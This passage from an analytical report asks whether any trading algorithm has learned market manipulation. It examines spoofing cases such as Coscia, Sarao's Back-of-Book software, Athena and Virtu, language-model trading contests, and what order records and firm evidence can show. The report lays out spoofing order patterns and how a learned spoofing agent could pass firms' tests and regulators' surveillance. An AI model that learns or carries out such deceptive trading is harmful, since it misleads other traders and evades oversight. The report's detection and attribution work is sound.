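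Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, instead suggests that liability should depend on how autonomous the system is, how predictable the harm was and how closely people supervised it. Choudhuri opposes making users and developers automatically liable for conduct they could not have foreseen, since this could discourage useful innovation. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 proposed a position between the two, making anyone who deploys AI strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, Tom Lin wants regulators and private firms to strengthen existing enforcement.

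### How these categories shape the public record

A spoofing conviction in the United States requires proof that a person intended to cancel the orders. Every conviction will therefore involve human intent, however common learned spoofing is, so a long list of convicted people is not evidence against algorithms having learned to spoof.

If an American authority found an algorithm that had learned to spoof, it would have good reason to charge the firm with weak controls instead of manipulation, because it could then avoid arguing about machine intent or reconstructing the algorithm's training. The firm might also prefer to settle over weak controls than to accept a finding of manipulation. The published notice could then describe missing tests and an unusual number of cancelled orders without mentioning that an algorithm had learned to place them, and a researcher who searched only for manipulation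 cases would miss it.

A European supervisor is more likely to classify the trading as manipulation, but it has little legal reason to explain where the strategy came from. Its decision could use the same words for a spoofing strategy that an algorithm learned as for one that a person programmed.

Other cases would leave no public record. In the EU and the UK, trading venues and firms must report suspicious orders to their supervisor, but those reports are confidential. The supervisor might ask the firm to fix the agent and take no further action. A firm that caught the problem early might describe it internally as a software fault.

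These outcomes provide different evidence for the four tests of a genuine case. A European finding of manipulation could establish that real orders reached a live market and met a legal definition, but might leave open whether a learned component chose them. An American controls case might establish only that real orders reached a live market. The authority could settle whether the behaviour was learned and whether anyone knew only by publishing details about the model and the firm's staff that it did not need to win the case.

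## Enforcement and supervisory cases that come closest

An authority might record learned spoofing under another name, so this section examines the closest real cases for what they establish about the trading program. A case meets the four tests if it involved real orders on a live market, the trading was manipulative, a learned component chose the orders, and no person specified, requested or knowingly kept the behaviour.

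In the best-documented cases, people designed the scheme. It is less clear where the behaviour came from in cases where the authority did not have to prove intent.

### Coscia's decoys

The case against Michael Coscia contains unusually full evidence that a person designed the scheme. He ran two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, on futures exchanges for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of copper futures trading described by the Seventh Circuit, Coscia placed a small order to sell at 32755, above the market price. His programs then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and he sold five contracts at his price. The programs next reversed the scheme by offering 184 contracts at falling prices, and he bought five contracts back at 32750. He gained one price step per contract. Coscia repeated this tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million, or about $3 for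 each of his more than 450,000 large orders.

Much of the evidence at trial was statistical. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. According to one study, only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, while 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders did. These figures are strong evidence of spoofing, but a program that had learned to spoof could produce them too.

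The evidence of human design came from the people involved. Jeremiah Park, the programmer, testified that Coscia wanted the large orders "[u]sed to pump [the] market", which Park understood to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. Coscia had told the CFTC that, after watching the screen for a long time, he noticed more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other, and he had a program made to create such lopsided markets. Byrd's simulated agent found a similar regularity by trial and error, but Coscia found it by observation and paid somebody to code it, so his case fails the tests of learning and human authorship.

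The trial also provides evidence on whether real traders keep responding to false orders, which simulations leave open. A witness from Teza Technologies said he lost $10,000 in an hour of trading with Coscia. Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets said his firm had probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". The scheme could therefore fool professional trading firms often enough to stay profitable for weeks.

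A learning agent able to place the same orders would have received plenty of feedback. In the earlier example of an agent testing one known scheme, about 240 attempts were enough to detect the profit, and Coscia's programs made many times more. This makes it more plausible that an agent could learn spoofing from a live market, at least in the conditions of 2011, but it does not show that any agent did.

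### A spoofing tool built to order

Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote custom software for Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Sarao used it in 2013 to spoof the market in E-mini futures on the S&P 500 share index. A false order looks most convincing at the best price, but it is also most likely to execute there. The software solved this problem, which the spoofer in the worked example also faced.

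The exchange filled orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis, and it moved an order to the back of the queue if the trader made it larger. Edge's "Back-of-Book" function took advantage of this. If Sarao had a bid for 500 contracts, the function waited until enough contracts had queued behind it, then reduced the bid to 499 and raised it to 500 again, which put it last. If anybody filled even part of the bid, the function immediately cancelled the rest. Sarao could therefore leave large orders at or near the best price with little risk that they would be filled.

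This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), which settled the CFTC's case against Edge. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order cites a statement of work in which Edge's staff wrote that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit on the join orders". It also cites emails, phone calls and web meetings. In at least one meeting, Edge's staff watched Sarao place orders in a simulator while he explained how he wanted the software to place and cancel them.

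The criminal case against Thakkar ended without a conviction. According to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), the judge acquitted him of conspiracy because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury then split ten to two in his favour on the two spoofing charges, and the Department of Justice decided not to retry him. The CFTC later agreed to drop its civil claims against him personally.

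None of this suggests that the software devised the scheme. The dispute was about what Thakkar knew, and the failure to prove the charge against him is not evidence that the software acted alone. Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* reports that Sarao conceded in testimony that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders and whether to use the Back-of-Book function. The software protected those orders by following hand-written rules.

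The outcome makes it even less likely that learned spoofing will come to light in a criminal trial, since prosecutors could not persuade a jury to convict a developer even though the developer's company had a written specification for the tool.

### Athena and the closing price

Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, manipulated prices with orders that it wanted to execute. The scheme depended on Nasdaq's closing auction, which fills orders submitted for the close at a single price. When buy orders for the close exceeded sell orders, Athena could agree to sell the missing shares in the auction and buy them in ordinary trading beforehand. It then traded heavily in the last two seconds before the close to move the closing price in its favour.

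For example, a firm agrees to sell 10,000 shares at the close. It buys 8,000 at $20.00 and the last 2,000 in the final two seconds, at an average of $20.03. The late buying lifts the price to $20.05. If the auction also settles at $20.05, the firm receives $200,500 for shares that cost $200,060 and makes $440. If it had bought all the shares at $20.00 and the price had stayed there, it would have made nothing.

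The SEC (2014) said that Athena did this on almost every trading day from June to December 2009, in thousands of stocks. Its trades made up more than 70 per cent of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close. Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

A learning agent could plausibly find this scheme, because it needs no false orders and the reward arrives within seconds. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman studied similar benchmark manipulation in simulation. But the SEC's evidence suggests that people devised Athena's scheme. Athena's staff code-named the algorithm that did the late trading "Gravy" and described its effect in emails as "owning the game". They also added algorithms called "Collars" to give Athena's auction orders priority over other traders' orders. According to the finance magazine CFO, the SEC's order quotes an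 email in which a manager, after the trading had once failed to move the price, wrote about doing "our gravy with enough size".

The SEC did not describe any learned component in Athena's algorithm, but because of that email, the manipulation would count as human-authored even if there were one. A manager who complains that the trading did not move the price knows what the algorithm is for, and keeping it running is then a human decision.

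### Virtu and a strategy the regulator did not object to

A French case comes closer, because the regulator found manipulation in a strategy that it did not consider improper in itself. In *Décision de la Commission des sanctions à l'égard des sociétés Euronext Paris* (2015), the enforcement committee of the AMF, France's markets regulator (not the Dutch AFM), ruled on trading by Madison Tyler Europe, a London firm of about a dozen people that later became Virtu Financial Europe.

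In 2009, the firm looked for small price differences between Euronext and four other trading platforms. Its main algorithm, "Soap", found the best price for a share on one platform and posted orders at slightly worse prices on the other four. If the best bid was €10.00 on Euronext, Soap might post a bid for 200 shares at €9.99 on each of the others. When somebody sold it 200 shares at €9.99, it immediately resold them to the €10.00 bidder, made €2 and cancelled its three other bids.

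The strategy worked only while the €10.00 bid remained. Each time that bid changed, Soap cancelled or modified all four of its orders and repositioned them. It could do this on both sides of the order book at once, for as long as the markets were open. As a result, according to the AMF, the firm sent 62.7 per cent of all messages on Euronext Paris in the 27 stocks under investigation but took part in only 2 per cent of trades. A quarter of its orders there lasted less than 10 milliseconds.

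Other traders saw these orders several milliseconds late. By then, many of the orders no longer existed, so the order book they saw was partly out of date. The committee ruled that the practice gave, or was likely to give, false or misleading indications of supply and demand. It fined the firm €5 million for market manipulation and for breaking Euronext's rules.

Euronext normally charged a penalty when a member sent more than 100 orders for each trade, but it exempted this firm for 16 months. Investigators estimated that the exemption saved the firm €19.16 million. The committee also fined Euronext €5 million for failing to act neutrally.

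This case shows that an algorithm can meet a legal definition of manipulation in a live market as a side effect of a strategy that a regulator accepts. The committee based its finding on the number and speed of the orders and their effect on the order book, and said it was not questioning the strategy itself or high-frequency trading. The same reasoning would have applied if a trained model had sent those orders.

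But the firm's programmers had written the rules that cancelled and moved the orders, so the case does not meet the requirement that a learned component chose the orders. The firm gave investigators the algorithm, and both sides agreed on how it worked. The case is an example of hand-written code that misleads other traders without having been built to do so.

The investigation also shows that a finding of this kind can take a lot of work. The AMF came across the firm in 2010 while examining order books for signs of price manipulation by another trader. Because investigators could not get complete data from every platform and had trouble synchronising the platforms' clocks, they narrowed the inquiry to 32 trading days. They then studied one stock on one day in detail. The ruling came more than six years after the trading.

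### The FCA's "potentially poorly designed algorithms"

The case with the most unanswered questions appears in a single paragraph of the FCA's *Market Watch 67* (2021), a newsletter on market conduct. Since 2017, the FCA had required the main British share-trading venues to provide their order book records. It received about 150 million messages a day and combined them into one view of the market. It then used its own surveillance algorithms to search for several kinds of manipulation, including spoofing, trading to move the closing price and wash trading, in which somebody trades with themselves to create the appearance of activity.

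The surveillance identified an algorithmic trading firm. The FCA had "potential concerns" about the market effect of the algorithms that carried out the firm's various trading strategies. After the FCA made enquiries, the firm adjusted "the relevant algorithm" and its control framework to help avoid its activity having "an undue influence on the market". The FCA listed the case among its non-enforcement outcomes, under the heading "Addressing potentially poorly designed algorithms".

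The FCA did not identify the firm or the shares, give the dates, or describe the pattern of orders. The trading was probably in British shares, because the FCA said it systematically collected order book data only for equity markets. The FCA did not say the trading was manipulative, and it never mentioned machine learning or AI.

It is impossible to tell from the newsletter whether any learning was involved. A firm could "adjust" an algorithm by rewriting a rule, lowering a size limit or retraining a model. "Poorly designed" suggests a programming mistake, but it could also describe a learning agent that was given a carelessly chosen reward.

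Ordinary code is the more likely explanation. The Dutch firms that the AFM studied a year later still used hand-written rules to turn predictions into orders. Orders from several strategies at one firm can also combine by accident into a pattern that looks like spoofing. The FCA's reference to the firm's "different trading strategies" is consistent with such an accident but does not confirm it.

The FCA's wording offers a little more evidence. In the newsletter's next item, the FCA reported "potential 'spoofing'" by a trader at another firm, so it was willing to name the practice in an anonymous account. Mishcon de Reya's *Algorithmic trading and market abuse* (2020) discusses the FCA's earlier concerns about market abuse by AI algorithms and warns that such an algorithm might make the "rational" choice to manipulate. If the FCA had known this was an example, it would have had a reason to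 say so. The evidence is weak, because such a short item leaves out almost everything.

The law firm WilmerHale made the connection between this case and AI in later commentary, so the case can't be cited as an example of AI manipulating a market. WilmerHale's *The risk of market abuse in algorithmic trading* describes the intervention as a reminder of the challenges of "increasingly complex algorithmic trading and AI systems", and also notes how little detail the FCA gave.

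The case still matters because it shows that a regulator's concern about an algorithm can end in a private adjustment. The FCA wrote that many outcomes of its work on suspected manipulation are not public, and that it intended to share more of them. If a learned strategy had been the cause, the FCA could have followed the same procedure and published the same paragraph.

Firms may not notice such problems until a regulator contacts them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* found that compliance staff's technical knowledge of algorithmic trading varied between firms. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* adds that firms' simulation tests tended to check whether an algorithm worked properly rather than whether it might behave abusively. A spoofing agent could pass such a test if its orders reached the exchange without errors.

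### Recent cases against named traders

A search of news reports and regulators' announcements up to October 2026 found no case in securities, energy or crypto markets that an authority attributed to a self-learning system, and no exchange disciplinary notice that mentions machine learning. Recent spoofing cases concern the conduct of particular people.

In September 2025, the CFTC settled with Brett Falloon and Flatiron Futures Traders over spoofing in share index futures between May and December 2022. According to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2025), the CFTC also banned Falloon from trading for 12 months.

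A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* describes a 2023 complaint alleging that the firm's chief executive had placed large false orders. On average, these allegedly made up more than 80 per cent of the contracts waiting at their price level. The defendants argued that the documents did not support the CFTC's theory, and the CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently, without a finding. As with Thakkar, the failure to prove a person's intent does not show that a machine was responsible, because the complaint accused a person of placing the orders.

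A British case relied even more heavily on order data. In 2022, the FCA published a decision that Diego Urra had manipulated the market in Italian government bond futures, alone and with two other traders. *Order and trade data analysis in recent spoofing investigations* (Leonard, Haas and Pegden, 2024) examines how the FCA reached that conclusion, apparently without direct evidence of the traders' intent, such as messages.

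In the FCA's main example, from June 2016, Urra offered 90 contracts for sale and sold some of them immediately. A few seconds later he placed an order to buy 444 contracts, two price steps below the best bid. Another trader bought the rest of his 90, and he cancelled the large order. The episode took about 12 seconds. The FCA counted 129 such occasions in two months. It relied on features such as the size of the large orders, how seldom they traded and how soon he cancelled them after the small orders traded. It also noted that the large orders were usually visible in full, while the traders more often concealed part of the smaller ones.

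Urra and the others denied wrongdoing, said they were hedging risks from client orders, and challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, which hears such cases afresh. Leonard and colleagues ask whether the FCA's examples were representative of all 129 occasions, and whether legitimate trading could have produced the same pattern.

People placed these orders, so this is not a case of learned manipulation. But it shows that the FCA was willing to make a public finding of manipulation based mainly on order data, as it might have to if the trader were a learning agent.

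### Language models trading with real money

In public trials of language models, a trained model certainly chooses the trades, but no authority has called the trading abusive. The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, a contest that the AI lab Nof1 ran in late 2025. Six language models each started with about $10,000 and traded on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. According to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025), the models placed orders directly on the exchange and traded against other participants.

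Nof1's own account, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, says that each model had the single goal of maximising profit and loss. At each decision, the model also received a measure of its risk-adjusted return. Such a goal does not require manipulation or rule it out.

The published results mainly concern profit. ForkLog (2025) reports that more than half of the models lost money in the first season, which ended on 3 November. Alibaba's Qwen3 MAX won with $12,231, and DeepSeek finished second with $10,489. DeepSeek's account had held $14,764 three days earlier, so it lost 29 per cent in three days. Nof1 itself warned that early successes might be luck. With swings this large, a model's final balance does not show whether it misled other traders.

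To find spoofing, an investigator would have to examine all the orders the models sent, including those cancelled unfilled. Datawallet says the contest publicly logged every trade, along with the model's stated reasoning and measures such as trading frequency and holding time, but a list of trades is not enough because a successful false order never becomes a trade. The search found no published analysis of the contest's orders for signs of manipulation.

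Such an analysis would probably find little. An account of about $10,000 limits the size of the orders a model can post, even with borrowed money, and a small order is unlikely to change how other traders see a busy market. The models also had only a short time to learn from their results.

A language model, however, might not need to learn spoofing from experience, because it could have read about it in its training data. If a model told only to make money then spoofed on an exchange, the case could still count as learned manipulation. If its logged reasoning said that it was placing an order to make others expect a price rise, that would be evidence about its strategy that an ordinary trading algorithm does not produce. The lack of such a statement would be much weaker evidence that the model was not manipulating the market, since its written reasoning may be incomplete.

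HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports the results of a similar test, Agentic Trader, which evaluated language models as independent traders in live foreign exchange markets. Another Alibaba Qwen model made the largest profit. The project aimed to find out whether the agents could make profitable decisions, not how their orders affected other traders.

### A database entry for something that had not happened

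The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI, which could include cases that financial regulators have not publicised. It separates incidents, which have happened, from hazards, which plausibly could. Its entry on trading, *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems*, is about the Bank of England's warning that trading models might learn to profit from market stress. The OECD classifies this as a hazard and states that "no incident has yet occurred".

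That sentence should not count as a finding that markets are free of learned manipulation. An AI system generated the entry's summary and classification from news coverage of a warning, without examining any orders. The OECD says the monitor's information does not represent its official views. The summary also describes AI systems "intentionally creating crises", which is stronger than the Bank's wording. Anyone counting entries about AI and market manipulation could mistake this one for an event.

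A monitor built from news reports would probably also miss a case like the one in *Market Watch 67*, because the FCA did not name the firm, took no enforcement action and did not mention AI in its account.

### The cases against the four tests

The table compares the main cases. "Unknown" means that the public account does not settle the point.

| Case | Real orders in a live market | Met a definition of manipulation | Learned component chose the orders | No person specified, requested or knowingly kept it |
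|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia, 2011 | Yes | Yes, conviction upheld | No, programmed rules | No, he commissioned it |
| Sarao's software from Edge, 2013 | Yes | Yes, in a settled order | No, Sarao and programmed rules | No, he specified it |
| Athena, 2009 | Yes | Yes, in a settled order | None described | No, staff knew its effect |
| Virtu, 2009 | Yes | Yes, in the AMF's 2015 ruling | No, programmed rules | No, programmers wrote the cancellation rules |
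| Firm in *Market Watch 67*, 2021 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Urra and two others, 2016 | Yes | Yes, according to the FCA, but contested | No, the traders did | No, the traders did it |
| Alpha Arena, 2025 | Yes | Unknown, no analysis of orders found | Yes | Unknown, no manipulation identified |

No public case found for this report passes all four tests. One may still exist, because regulators keep many outcomes private and the account in *Market Watch 67* is too short to show whether learning was involved. The FCA could settle that case by saying what kind of algorithm the firm had adjusted. An outside researcher could begin investigating Alpha Arena with a complete record of the models' orders, including cancelled ones.

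## Why order records rarely show whether a strategy was learned

The FCA found the firm described in *Market Watch 67* by searching order book records, but it could not have determined from those records alone whether the firm's algorithm had learned its behaviour. The records contain what a trader sent to the market and when. Attributing a trading pattern to training, a programmer's instructions or accident depends on knowing how the firm built the system.

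### What supervisors can see

An exchange's records list every new order, change, cancellation and trade, with its price, size and time. They can be precise enough to identify a single episode of trading. The FCA had not published exact times for its main example of Diego Urra's trading, but Leonard and colleagues searched data from the Eurex exchange and found one episode that matched. The small sell order arrived at 7:47:51.994 and the large buy order at about 7:47:59.618. The midpoint between the best bid and the best offer then rose by one price step.

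EU and UK records also identify who or what made the investment decision. Under *Identification of the relevant parties*, a UK rule that originated in the EU, a trading venue must record which member submitted each order and which person or algorithm within that member was responsible for the decision. Firms fill in a similar field in their own records, entering a national identity number for a person or a code of up to 50 characters for an algorithm, according to the FCA Handbook's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016) explains that algorithms need identifiers because whatever decides where and how to execute an order may be responsible for market abuse, and supervisors need to know what it was.

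Supervisors do not automatically receive all of this. The European Commission (2016) noted that firms must report their transactions by the end of the next working day, but only have to provide order records on request, and must keep them for five years. A successful false order never becomes a transaction, so a supervisor that looked only at the daily reports would see the spoofer's small sale and miss the large bid. The FCA avoids this problem for British shares by collecting the main venues' order books.

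The US Consolidated Audit Trail tracks orders in listed shares and options from when a broker receives them until they trade or the customer cancels them, and links each order to a broker and a customer account. It does not cover futures, which Coscia and Sarao traded, so an investigator of a similar case would need the futures exchange's records.

Firms and venues also send supervisors reports of orders they judge suspicious, but few of these reports have concerned manipulation. Ghose (2020), in *Monitoring FICC markets and the impact of machine learning*, quotes an FCA director's statement that insider dealing accounted for 86 per cent of the reports in 2018, which leaves 14 per cent for everything else, including spoofing. Ghose adds that traditional surveillance systems produced a very large number of alerts, few of which led to a report. An exchange that reports another company's orders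 also cannot know what kind of model generated them.

### What the records leave out

An algorithm's identifier does not show what kind of algorithm it is. The FCA Handbook's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* requires a separate identifier for each set of code or trading strategy. A firm could call a hand-written program ALG-17 and a neural network ALG-18, and a supervisor would learn from the identifiers only that the two were different. The order record has no field for the type of model, the reward it was trained on, its training history or the versions the firm tested and rejected.

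An algorithm's identifier may also stay the same while its behaviour changes. The AFM notes that a self-learning algorithm can drift because of new data or market feedback, even if nobody alters its code. ALG-18 could therefore start spoofing in May after trading honestly in March. A supervisor could see the change in its orders, but could not tell from the identifier whether the firm had retrained the model, changed a setting or given it different work.

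Firms have also applied identifiers inconsistently. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* cites research by Coombs on a German law that inspired much of the EU regime. Coombs found that firms interpreted the rules on labelling algorithms creatively, and that their notifications to regulators often lagged behind changes to the algorithms.

Order records also list only one person when several people within a firm make an investment decision together. The firm names the person with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. A strategy shaped by a researcher, a trained model and a trader could likewise appear under a single code.

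### One pattern with three possible causes

Suppose the best bid for a share is $100.00, the best offer is $100.02, and a supervisor finds this sequence in the order record:

| Time | Algorithm | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | ALG-17 | Offers 1,000 shares at $100.02 |
| 10:00:00.200 | ALG-17 | Bids for 10,000 shares at $99.99 |
| 10:00:00.900 | ALG-17 | Sells the 1,000 shares at $100.02 |
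| 10:00:00.905 | ALG-17 | Cancels the bid for 10,000 shares |

A program with three hand-written rules could produce the same order pattern as one that learned to spoof. When it has shares to sell, it posts an offer, adds a bid ten times as large just below the best price, and cancels the bid as soon as the offer fills. Coscia's programs worked in much the same way.

A learned policy could produce the same four events without any such rules, if training had rewarded large bids before a sale and prompt cancellation afterwards. The firm's code would then only pass market data to the model and send the orders it outputs.

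An honest market maker could also have placed these orders. It offers 1,000 shares because that is all it has, and it wants to buy 10,000 at $99.99 because it expects to resell them for more. When somebody buys its shares, it infers that demand is rising and raises its estimate of the share's value. Its old bid is now too low to attract sellers, so it cancels that bid to post a higher one.

More data can help test the honest explanation. Leonard and colleagues warn that most orders end in cancellation, and that a firm with several overlapping strategies can produce a spoofing pattern by coincidence. An investigator would therefore check whether ALG-17 usually posts a new bid after cancelling the old one, how often its large bids trade compared with bids of similar size from other firms, and when those large bids appear. If they were present 30 per cent of the time when ALG-17 had shares to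 sell and 1 per cent of the time when it did not, it would be hard to believe that they were genuine attempts to buy.

These checks do not distinguish programmed spoofing from learned spoofing. A trading policy can be described as a probability for each possible order in each state of the market. If a programmer's rules and a trained model assign the same probabilities, they will produce the same kinds of records, and collecting more records will not help identify which system sent the orders.

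Small details in order records are unreliable clues to whether a strategy was learned. In the Urra case, the FCA noted that the large orders were often for the same number of contracts, which it considered inconsistent with hedging. A program with a fixed order size would produce this pattern, but so would a learning agent with only a few sizes to choose from. Very regular cancellation times might come from a hand-written timer attached to a learned model.

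The records would be more informative if the agent had learned while trading live. An investigator might then see it try bids of many sizes and gradually settle on those that preceded profitable sales. But staff who adjust a hand-written program's settings every day could produce a similar pattern. A model trained in a simulator might show no such pattern, because the firm would connect it to the exchange only after it had learned to spoof.

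### Evidence inside the firm

To establish where the pattern came from, an investigator would need material that only the firm or its algorithm's supplier is likely to have. The table shows what each kind of evidence might look like.

| Evidence | Programmed spoofer | Learned spoofer | Honest market maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A rule posts the large bid and cancels it after the sale | The code lets a model choose the bid and its cancellation | The code sets both quotes from an estimate of value |
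| Model versions | The pattern starts when a rule changes | The pattern starts with a newly trained version | The pattern follows changes in price or position |
| Training logs | No model learned to choose the bid | Large bids gain value because later sales improve | Any model that chose the bid gained from buying |
| Staff messages | Somebody asks for the effect | Nobody mentions it, or somebody is surprised by it | Staff discuss quoting and hedging |
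| Replay without the large bids | Sales bring in less | Sales bring in less | Sales change little, but purchases fall |

Reading the code can quickly settle the question if the scheme is written into it, as it was in Coscia's case. A learned model's code shows which orders the model could choose and what reward it received, but the strategy is in the model's weights, which may be thousands of numbers that nobody can read as rules.

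Ghose notes that firms often discover a human trader's misconduct through emails and chat messages, and that an algorithm leaves no such trail. But Ghose adds that an investigator can in principle examine an algorithm and its training data, which may not be possible with a decision made in somebody's head. This requires the firm to have kept the right version of the algorithm and the right data.

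The rejected versions of a model matter because choosing among them is part of training. Suppose a firm tests 20 models. Nineteen earn about $400 a day, and one earns $1,200 while cancelling ten times as many large bids. The full results would show why the firm chose that model and whether the staff who chose it had the cancellation figures. If the firm deleted the other 19, an investigator would have only the profitable model and a manager's statement that it performed best.

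Replaying the model can show what the large bids were for. The investigator would first load the version that was running at the time and feed it the market data from just before each suspicious bid. If it produced different orders, either it was the wrong version or another part of the system had placed the bids.

The investigator's next step is to block bids above, say, 1,000 shares and compare the results with and without the block. If proceeds fall with the block, as they would by $20 in the worked example of spoofing, the large bids were making money by influencing other traders. An honest market maker would lose the profit from its purchases, but would still sell its shares at much the same price.

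This comparison needs a simulator in which other traders react to orders, and its result depends on whether those reactions are realistic. A cautious investigator would repeat it with several kinds of simulated trader, though the firm would probably dispute all of them.

A further test could show whether training favoured the bids because they misled other traders. The investigator would retrain the model from scratch with the same reward and permitted orders, but among simulated traders who ignore everything below the best bid. If the large bids no longer appeared, the model had probably learned to use them from other traders' reactions. If they still appeared, it might have posted them for another reason, or because nothing in its training discouraged them. Training usually involves randomness, so one new run would not be enough.

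None of these experiments reveals what people knew. For that, an investigator would need messages, test reports and records of who had read them.

### Whether firms would have kept the evidence

The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms gives some idea of what an investigator might find. The FCA read each firm's most recent self-assessment and validation report, requested further data and met the firms. Most had a complete inventory of their algorithms, and many of the inventories included each algorithm's purpose. An investigator could compare that purpose with the algorithm's orders. If ALG-17 was listed as only selling shares for clients, its bids for 10,000 shares would need explaining.

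The FCA's review found that simulation tests at some firms focused on whether an algorithm worked, and that staff considered conduct risks more thoroughly in surveillance after trading had begun. The FCA did not say how many firms did this, so the finding is not evidence that most firms neglect these risks before release. But where a firm has not tested an algorithm for manipulation before release, an investigator has no baseline for its later behaviour. If ALG-17 spoofed in May, the investigator could not look up whether it already did so when it was released or had changed since.

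Some evidence may belong to another company. Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulation tests, and some did not have a good understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. An investigator might have to ask the supplier for the training logs, and the supplier might be in another country and have no contract requiring it to keep them.

The 19 practitioners interviewed in 2021 for *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* described similar weaknesses. An expert on algorithmic trading said that many machine learning decisions were hard to track and lacked "a very clear audit trail". One senior manager had worked in algorithmic compliance for much of their career but could not read code. Another believed compliance staff could only go by what the programmer told them. The interviewees came from the author's professional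 network and may not be typical. Still, their accounts suggest that a firm's compliance department could struggle to answer a supervisor's questions.

The AFM proposed in 2026 that firms should at least document model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective and human interventions. With these records, an investigator could match the start of a pattern to a particular version, see what the firm was rewarding the model for at the time, and check whether anyone had intervened. The proposal was put forward for debate and is not binding.

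The list would still leave out two things an investigator needs: the rejected versions of a model and the simulated market in which it learned. Keeping every version could be expensive for a firm that trains thousands, but the firm could keep the settings and a summary of the results for each one, and store in full only those that came close to release.

EU rules already require firms to be able to reconstruct their trading decisions. But a firm could comply by showing which market data the model received and which order it chose. That would explain how ALG-17 came to place a bid at 10:00:00.200, but not why training had made the model favour large bids before a sale, which is what attribution requires.

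### Inferring learning from outside the firm

Researchers outside the firms lack data on which market participants rely on which algorithms, as Goldstein noted in 2026. A supervisor can ask a firm what ALG-17 is, but an academic who buys order data from an exchange usually cannot even tell which orders came from the same trader.

One indirect method, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer a trader's objective from its orders by looking for a reward that would make those orders sensible.

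The worked example shows how this could expose a spoofer. The false bid is worth posting only while the chance of a fill is below one in six. An algorithm that posts large bids when a fill is unlikely, and withdraws them whenever the chance rises above that level, is behaving as though a fill would cost it money. An honest buyer would generally welcome a better chance of buying at the chosen price.

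The inference is uncertain because different objectives can lead to the same orders. A market maker that tries to avoid holding many shares might also withdraw a large bid when a fill becomes likely. Like some of the market makers in García Arenas's model, a manipulator might have no reason to avoid a fill. The method could therefore miss that manipulator and wrongly flag the market maker that was limiting its holdings.

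Even a perfect estimate of a trading system's objective would not show whether its strategy was learned. Coscia wanted profit, and so would the designers of a learning agent that spoofed. Inverse reinforcement learning could show that both systems behaved as if they were maximising profit from misleading orders, but not that a person had devised one scheme and a machine the other.

Another approach is to look for when a trader's behaviour changed. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu did this for German petrol stations in a 2024 study. Pricing software had become widely available in about 2017, but the researchers did not know which stations had adopted it. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. If at least two of these measures changed at around the same time, they treated the station as an adopter. Where two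 stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

This works for petrol stations because software can change prices much more often than a manager would, and because each price belongs to a known station. Trading firms automated their orders long ago, so replacing a hand-written rule with a learned model may not make a firm's orders faster or more frequent. A firm's behaviour may also change abruptly because of a new exchange fee, a volatile week or a different client. The petrol study was designed to detect pricing software in general, whether or not it had learned its strategy.

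A supervisor could use the method more effectively, because a supervisor can follow one algorithm by its identifier and ask the firm when it released each version. Suppose ALG-17 cancelled a large bid after 2 in every 1,000 sales until 4 May and after 30 in every 1,000 from 5 May, and the firm had installed a newly trained model on the night of 4 May. The timing would not prove that the model had learned to spoof, since the firm might have changed a rule in the same update, but the investigator would know which version and training logs to request.

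### What silence proves

If supervisors, researchers and firms would all struggle to recognise learned manipulation, the absence of a publicly identified case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The earlier calculation for one supervisor's silence also applies to the silence of everyone who might identify a case. Let p be the probability, before considering that silence, that at least one real case has occurred. Let q be the probability that somebody would have publicly identified such a case as learned manipulation.

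There are two ways to end up with no public case. Either a case occurred and nobody publicly identified it, which has probability p(1 − q), or no case occurred, which has probability 1 − p. Together these add up to 1 − pq. The probability that a case has occurred, given the silence, is therefore:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The table applies the formula to some illustrative values. None of them is a measurement.

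| Probability before considering the silence (p) | After silence, if q is 5% | After silence, if q is 25% | After silence, if q is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 43% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 64% |

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a case has occurred, and let q be the chance that such a case would have become public. The absence of reported cases should hardly change their mind if q is 5 per cent, but should make them fairly confident that there has been no case if q is 80 per cent. Most of the disagreement about what the absence of reports means is therefore about the value of q.

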